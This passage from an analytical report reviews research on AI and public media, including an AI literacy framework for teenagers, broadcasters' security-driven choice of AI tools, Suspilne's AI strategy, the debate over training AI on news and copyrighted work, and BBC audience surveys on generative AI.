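*What does AI Literacy look like for young people aged 14–19?* explains that We Are Open Co-op started from the view that AI literacy extends digital literacy and is not a separate field. This view has a practical advantage, because teenagers who have learned to ask who runs a website can apply the same habit to a chatbot. The habit has limits, though, because a chatbot's answer may have no identifiable author and the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

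The co-op had about three months for the project. It collected around 40 existing frameworks and used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help cut them to 25. It then rated each one red, yellow or green on seven criteria, including how it defined AI, whom it was for and whether it listed specific skills. We Are Open Co-op's *What makes for a good AI Literacy framework?* discloses the use of AI but does not mention anyone checking the 15 or so frameworks that were dropped. Only one framework was green on all seven criteria, and it came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is a framework for classifying AI systems, which is an odd top result in a search for something to teach teenagers and suggests that the criteria favoured clear, reputable documents over useful lessons.

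According to Belshaw's summary, the co-op also held 35 interviews with experts, but the earlier post refers to "interviews or surveys" with more than 35 people, so some may only have answered a questionnaire. We Are Open Co-op's *Core Values for AI Literacy* thanks 41 people, including BRAID's Ewa Luger. The co-op planned to show a draft to invited experts and BBC representatives in June 2025.

From this work the team concluded that existing resources favour technical skills over critical judgement, give teachers too little support and fall short on equity. Its own framework has six elements:

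- understanding how AI systems work and the circumstances in which people make and use them
- using AI tools in practice, and doing so responsibly
- being creative with AI and having a say in how it develops
- gaining the confidence to adapt and to keep learning throughout life
- judging AI systems, and what they produce, with a critical eye
- recognising what AI means for ethics, society and the environment

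It comes with a guide to assessing the six. Heravi's description of literacy for journalists falls mostly under responsible use and ethical awareness. In the teenagers' version, literacy also includes taking part in shaping the technology and, if they wish, refusing it.

The report recommends that public broadcasters make creative learning material that combines technical and critical skills. Belshaw argues that they are suited to this because they can respond to new issues and youth culture faster than schools can, and because they can be impartial, whereas commercial material tends to concentrate on how to use generative AI. The second reason is stronger. A company that sells a chatbot has little incentive to teach teenagers when not to use it, while the BBC loses nothing if they don't.

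### Downes's doubts

In a commentary, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, welcomed parts of the report but had two reservations. He was "a bit sceptical" that the names of literacies should all begin with "c". He was criticising *Dimensions of AI Literacies*, a scheme by Angela Gunder, one of the experts the co-op consulted. The six elements don't follow that pattern, so the objection doesn't apply to them directly, but they do overlap. It is hard to evaluate an AI system critically without understanding it, and a teacher marking work might struggle to say whether a pupil had shown understanding or critical evaluation.

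Downes also has a reservation about the five values on which the co-op bases its framework, which include equity, human rights and human agency. He supports equality and human rights but isn't sure they belong in a definition of AI literacy. A teenager could understand AI very well without caring about equity. The co-op answers that its experts had raised the need for an ethical basis "time and again", and that public broadcasters already work to values such as accountability and universal access.

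Downes is probably right about the definition. If literacy includes holding certain opinions, an assessment could mark pupils on their politics, which would be a problem for a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality. But much of what the co-op says about equity concerns the provider rather than the pupil, such as making resources accessible and giving particular attention to digitally disadvantaged young people. Those are reasonable demands to make of the BBC, but they don't need to be part of the definition of literacy. Downes also quotes with approval the report's view that these competencies can't be "delivered" but "only developed", which implies that a single video or lesson won't be enough.

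In October 2025, about six months before the framework came out, the BBC's children's and education department launched its own guide for the same age group, the Bitesize Guide to AI. *Supporting teenagers with the BBC Bitesize Guide to AI* (Bradbury, 2025) cites a BBC survey in which 30% of teenagers were worried about AI's impact and 24% struggled to know where to learn about it or how best to use it. No public source connects the guide with the framework, though BBC staff may have seen the draft by then. The survey shows some demand for such help, but the co-op's posts and Belshaw's summary describe no trial of the framework with teenagers.

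## Surveys, expert workshops and scoping reports on AI in public media

The BBC interviews cover one large, well-resourced broadcaster. Kate Wright, who studies media and politics, used her BRAID fellowship to look at public broadcasters around the world, so her work can suggest which difficulties they share. She designed the project with the Public Media Alliance, a global association of public broadcasters. In *SPS academic receives BRAID Fellowship to investigate the use of AI*, published by the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, she promised the "first global map" of the AI tools that public media use. She also planned to ask how each organisation understands and applies responsible AI. The 18-month fellowship began in May 2024 with £167,000 from the AHRC, and the Public Media Alliance published a 34-page report from it in July 2025.

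### How 13 broadcasters choose their tools

An article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, *Public service media put security first when choosing AI tools*, summarises Wright's interviews with 13 public media organisations on five continents. It doesn't name the organisations, so it's unclear whether the BBC took part. It dates the interviews "throughout 2024 and 2025", but the report came out in July 2025, so the article may describe a later publication from the same project.

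The main finding is that these organisations put data privacy and national security first when choosing AI tools. Many of them face a high risk of cyberattack from criminal gangs, terrorist groups and hostile states, particularly Russia and China. A reporter who uploads an interview with a dissident to a transcription service, for example, is trusting that company with the dissident's safety. Some broadcasters also count as critical infrastructure in an emergency, which makes them even more careful. But several worried that a government could use security as an excuse to interfere with their editorial decisions.

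More than half of the tools came from the United States. Wright worries that the Trump administration's removal of risk-based AI regulation could leave American suppliers open to political interference. She recommends that broadcasters favour suppliers in full democracies and regularly check suppliers' privacy policies and where their data is stored. The checks are easier to carry out, because a broadcaster that already depends on American software can't quickly replace it and would first have to decide whether the United States is still a full democracy.

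Richer broadcasters built their own tools or paid large technology companies a premium to reduce the risk. The BBC does both, though it may not have been among the organisations where Wright interviewed people. Poorer broadcasters often turned to local start-ups, partly to support innovation at home. Testing a tool before buying it is slow and expensive, and interest was growing in a shared database with guidance for public media. But broadcasters are reluctant to discuss particular tools, in case an attacker learns what they use. They sometimes talk informally, but often without the poorer organisations under threat from authoritarian states, which probably need the advice most.

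That reluctance may also make the map incomplete, because a broadcaster that won't tell its peers what it uses may not tell a researcher everything either. The thirteen organisations show that the same worry turns up in very different countries, but they are too few to show how common it is. The phrase "more than half the tools" counts products and doesn't show how heavily anyone relies on them.

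### Did BRAID shape Suspilne's strategy?

Macapagal reported that BRAID's work influenced the AI strategy of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. This is the most concrete effect anyone has claimed for BRAID's work on public media. Wright's fellowship is the most likely source of the influence, because it is the BRAID project about public media abroad.

Suspilne's *AI Strategy* (2026) doesn't confirm this. It names Sophia Krauel as its main developer and thanks many people, including staff of the BBC, its international charity BBC Media Action, the European Broadcasting Union and the German training organisation DW Akademie, but it never mentions BRAID, Wright or the University of Edinburgh. The European Union helped to fund the strategy. Wright's findings could still have reached the authors through a conversation or a report that they didn't cite. But the claim comes from the institute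 that hosts BRAID, and universities have good reason to look for signs that their research has had an effect. Because it thanks BBC staff, the strategy offers better evidence of the BBC's influence than of BRAID's.

Some of the contents resemble the research. Suspilne will assess the security risks of every new tool, and it prefers software it builds and hosts itself, partly to control its data. A broadcaster in a country at war would probably want both anyway. Suspilne also plans to give each department an "AI Multiplier", a colleague who helps others and reports problems, much like the go-to person the Edinburgh team recommended for BBC newsrooms. The idea is common in large organisations, so the similarity doesn't show where Suspilne got it.

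Suspilne's strategy departs from Wright's finding that building tools in-house was mostly for richer broadcasters. Its "core bet" is that AI-assisted coding has made software cheap enough for its own employees to write much of what they need. An employee proposes a tool, an AI agent checks the idea against set criteria and drafts a brief, and two managers review it. The employee then builds a prototype in an isolated environment before engineers move it to Suspilne's servers. In a staff survey in April 2026, 290 employees submitted ideas. If the strategy works, the divide between rich and poor broadcasters that Wright described may already be narrowing. But the software will need maintenance, which may be difficult for an AI team with six core members.

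Suspilne's management approved the two-year plan on 3 August 2026, according to Suspilne's announcement, so it is too early for results. Suspilne is giving low priority to products that put AI output directly in front of audiences, because errors could damage trust and a popular chatbot could be expensive to run. Yet one of its two flagship products for the first year is "Ask Suspilne", which will answer questions using the broadcaster's verified journalism.

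Suspilne complains that AI systems reuse journalism without proper credit or payment, but it also wants them to rely on its reporting when people ask about the war. It therefore plans to make its archive easier for AI systems to read. Many news publishers face the same choice. Keeping articles away from AI companies may protect a publisher's income but leave chatbots to answer from worse sources.

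### The closed workshop on news as data

BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute held an expert workshop on this problem in November 2024. Their *Journalism and generative AI* (2025) concerns the use of news for both training and grounding. Training uses articles to build a model, while grounding means that a finished system looks up articles and bases its answer on them. The difference matters commercially. An article from 2019 may be useful for training, but a chatbot answering a question about this morning's budget needs this morning's reporting, and a reader who gets the answer from the chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site.

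Major news publishers took part, along with specialists in AI and language processing, lawyers, legal scholars and copyright experts. They addressed three questions:

- What is happening in news publishing as AI companies use news as data?
- What concerns does this raise for publishers and for society?
- Which solutions or safeguards could support publishers and keep a variety of public interest news going?

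Some publishers had already sued AI companies, and others had sold them licences. Lawsuits are slow and costly, but may establish a rule that helps everybody. Licences bring in money sooner, but mostly suit publishers large enough to negotiate them. Suspilne has since started an alliance of Ukrainian media and technology companies that aims, among other things, to agree on how AI developers may use their content.

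The workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. A publisher's lawyer can therefore speak more frankly about a confidential deal than on a public panel. But outsiders can't check a claim against the speaker's interests, and the organisers' description doesn't show whether the BBC attended. A meeting like this is good for finding out what worries the informed people its organisers chose to invite, though it can't establish how much traffic or income publishers have lost.

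### The copyright submission

The British government was considering a wider copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. Its proposal, known as option 3, would have let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Nine BRAID researchers, including Heravi and Bryan-Kinns, the fellows partnered with the BBC, responded in February 2025 in *BRAID Researchers' Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* (Bryan-Kinns, Bunz, Collett and colleagues). The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, so the response may not reflect the views of the BBC or BRAID.

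The researchers who answered the government's main question all rejected option 3. Clementine Collett, who studies generative AI and the novel at the University of Cambridge, made the fullest case, arguing that an opt-out assumes writers know about it, understand it and have time to use it for every copy of their work. She cited a survey of more than 13,500 authors in which 91% said that developers should ask permission before training on their work. In her own initial survey of about 150 authors and publishers, some had already lost work to AI. Authors have an obvious interest in being asked, so neither survey settles the matter, but together they suggest that developers shouldn't treat an author's failure to opt out as consent.

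The most awkward practical problem with an opt-out is that copies of a work may not carry it. A photographer might reserve the rights on her own website, but a developer could still find the same picture on a fan page without that notice. Heravi asked whether an artist who posts on a platform such as Instagram could opt out there. Bryan-Kinns argued that an opt-in would remove this problem, because no copy would be available for training without permission. He also thought it could create a market for work made specifically to train AI.

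Kate Miltner of the University of Sheffield pointed out that companies sometimes ignore requests to take material down even when the law requires them to respond. This is a good reason not to rely on an opt-out, though such a company could also ignore an opt-in requirement. Either system needs a way to find out what a model was trained on, which is why Collett's version includes transparency and auditing. Anna-Maria Sichani, who works on digital heritage, was slightly more favourable to the government's plan. She thought its transparency measures could partly address museums' and libraries' concerns about commercial use of their open collections.

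There is a reasonable case for a wider exception. Language models learn from work with a vast number of owners, many of them hard to trace. A developer who had to ask each one would probably sign deals with only a few big publishers, and a start-up or university would struggle to afford even that. Developers could also train their models in a country with looser rules and still sell them in Britain. Collett replied that more data doesn't necessarily make a better model and that the government should encourage models that need less of it. That weakens the case for unlimited copying, but it doesn't make rights cheaper to clear. Her suggestion of royalties is more promising, because a collective scheme could pay many authors without negotiating with each one.

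The argument for an exception is also stronger for training than for grounding, where a chatbot may compete directly with the article it has just used. Caterina Moruzzi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wanted owners to have finer choices, such as letting search engines find a work while refusing its use in training. That would suit a broadcaster such as Suspilne, which wants people to find its journalism through AI. The BBC has interests on both sides because it owns a huge archive and trains models. The government published option 3 in December 2024, so a response to it doesn't show where UK policy stands in late 2026.

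### RIC's five research gaps

In October 2025 RIC published its own scoping report on AI and journalism, separately from BRAID. A scoping report surveys a field to decide what to study next. The Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures' *Building a public interest approach to AI in the news* summarises the five gaps it found:

- how to judge newsroom AI by the goals of journalism, public service and democracy
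- what dependence on technology companies does to broadcasters' editorial and strategic independence
- how to build a culture of responsible AI that goes beyond training staff
- how communities would want AI to support local news, and where they would want to keep it out
- what young people need from news as AI increasingly comes between them and its publishers

RIC found plenty of work already under way on misinformation, fact-checking, deepfake detection, AI skills and uses of large models. It then looked for important questions that researchers had neglected, approached too narrowly or had new reason to ask. Studying young people, for instance, has become more pressing because the UK is lowering the voting age to 16. These tests are sensible but leave a lot to judgement. The summary doesn't explain how RIC weighed one gap against another, so another team could apply the same tests and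 choose a different set of five gaps.

Evaluation may be the most useful item on the list, as Suspilne's strategy shows. Suspilne will count its internal tools as a success if teams report savings in time, cost or effort, or an increase in quality or scale. It will judge its audience products by measures including traffic and subscribers. A tool could do well on most of these measures while making the reporting blander or leading every regional newsroom to pursue the same stories. To notice this, a broadcaster would have to compare its journalism before and after adopting the tool, which takes far longer than counting hours saved.

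The Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures (RIC) wants researchers to map which outside companies public media organisations rely on and to study how that dependence affects them. Wright's interviews begin this mapping. The gap RIC identifies in newsroom culture closely matches what the Edinburgh team and Cools found at the BBC, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because people who know each other's work well are likely to arrive at similar lists. RIC names BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute among its partners, and Bronwyn Jones works for both RIC and BRAID. RIC also intends to pursue these priorities itself, so the report is partly a plan for its own future work. The report is good evidence of what a well-informed group thinks is missing, but not of whether the public would choose the same questions.

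### What audiences told the BBC

The BBC's *Generative AI and Audiences*, which is not a BRAID or RIC project, gives some idea of the public's view. The polling company Ipsos conducted a ten-minute online survey of 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 across the UK in April and May 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. It also ran six two-hour online workshops. The BBC reports 36 participants in the text, although a table in the appendix allows for ten people per workshop, or 60 in all.

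| Survey result, spring 2025 | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| Had at least heard of generative AI | 98% |
| Had used it | 58% |
| Used it every week | 35% |
| Felt nervous about its use in media and entertainment | 58% |
| Thought it would make online disinformation worse | 50% |
| Wanted government and independent regulators to be responsible for governing AI in media | 63% |
| Would be more likely to trust AI in the newsroom if someone had fact-checked the output | 43% |

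Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* also reports that 70% prefer human-made films and 78% prefer online news written by people. In its notes, the BBC attributes both figures to another survey, the Ipsos AI Monitor, so they don't come from the 2,000 people in the BBC's sample.

Workshop participants accepted AI for background music, special effects and audio versions of written articles. They objected to cloning presenters' voices and to AI writing scripts or original news stories. They also rejected AI voices for live sports commentary, because they valued the commentator's experience and banter. The BBC's practice of turning radio football commentary into live text fits these views, since a person still does the commentating. It is less clear whether participants would accept Style Assist, because a journalist reports the story but AI rewrites it. One woman said she wouldn't mind AI writing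 a headline but would want to know if it had written a summary.

The BBC also reports that attitudes have hardened since its 2023 research, for example towards AI images in news. Both studies were qualitative and compare discussions in small groups, so the change could partly reflect who took part.

These results support the researchers' emphasis on accountability. Participants wanted to know who had checked AI-assisted work and who would answer for mistakes, and a simple label was often not enough. Cools found that BBC staff disagreed over whether viewers care about such explanations. People do care when a researcher asks them, but they may not stop to read an explanation before watching a programme. To find out, the BBC would have to put the labels on screen and track who opens them.

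Fewer than half of adults said fact-checking would make them more likely to trust AI in the newsroom, so human review may reassure people less than editors hope. Sixty-three percent want outside governance, but some of the broadcasters in Wright's research fear interference from their own governments. The published figure combines government with independent regulators, which a public broadcaster would view very differently. The published results barely cover dependence on technology companies, which concerns both Wright and RIC, so they can't show whether audiences mind it.

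The finding that audiences want people to make programmes and news suits the BBC, which employs thousands of people to do so, but independent research has produced similar findings. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is based on a survey in six countries, including the UK. According to *What the public wants* (2025), an article on Journalism.co.uk, the survey found that people strongly value human oversight and have little trust in AI-generated journalism, even as more of them use AI for news.

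Opinion surveys measure attitudes like these well but are poor predictors of what people will do. In the BBC's survey, only 13% of those who used AI had it generate news summaries. Ofcom found in 2026 that one in five Britons gets news through AI, but it asked a different question, so the two figures don't give a growth rate. They do suggest that many people will accept an AI version of the news when it is the quickest to get.
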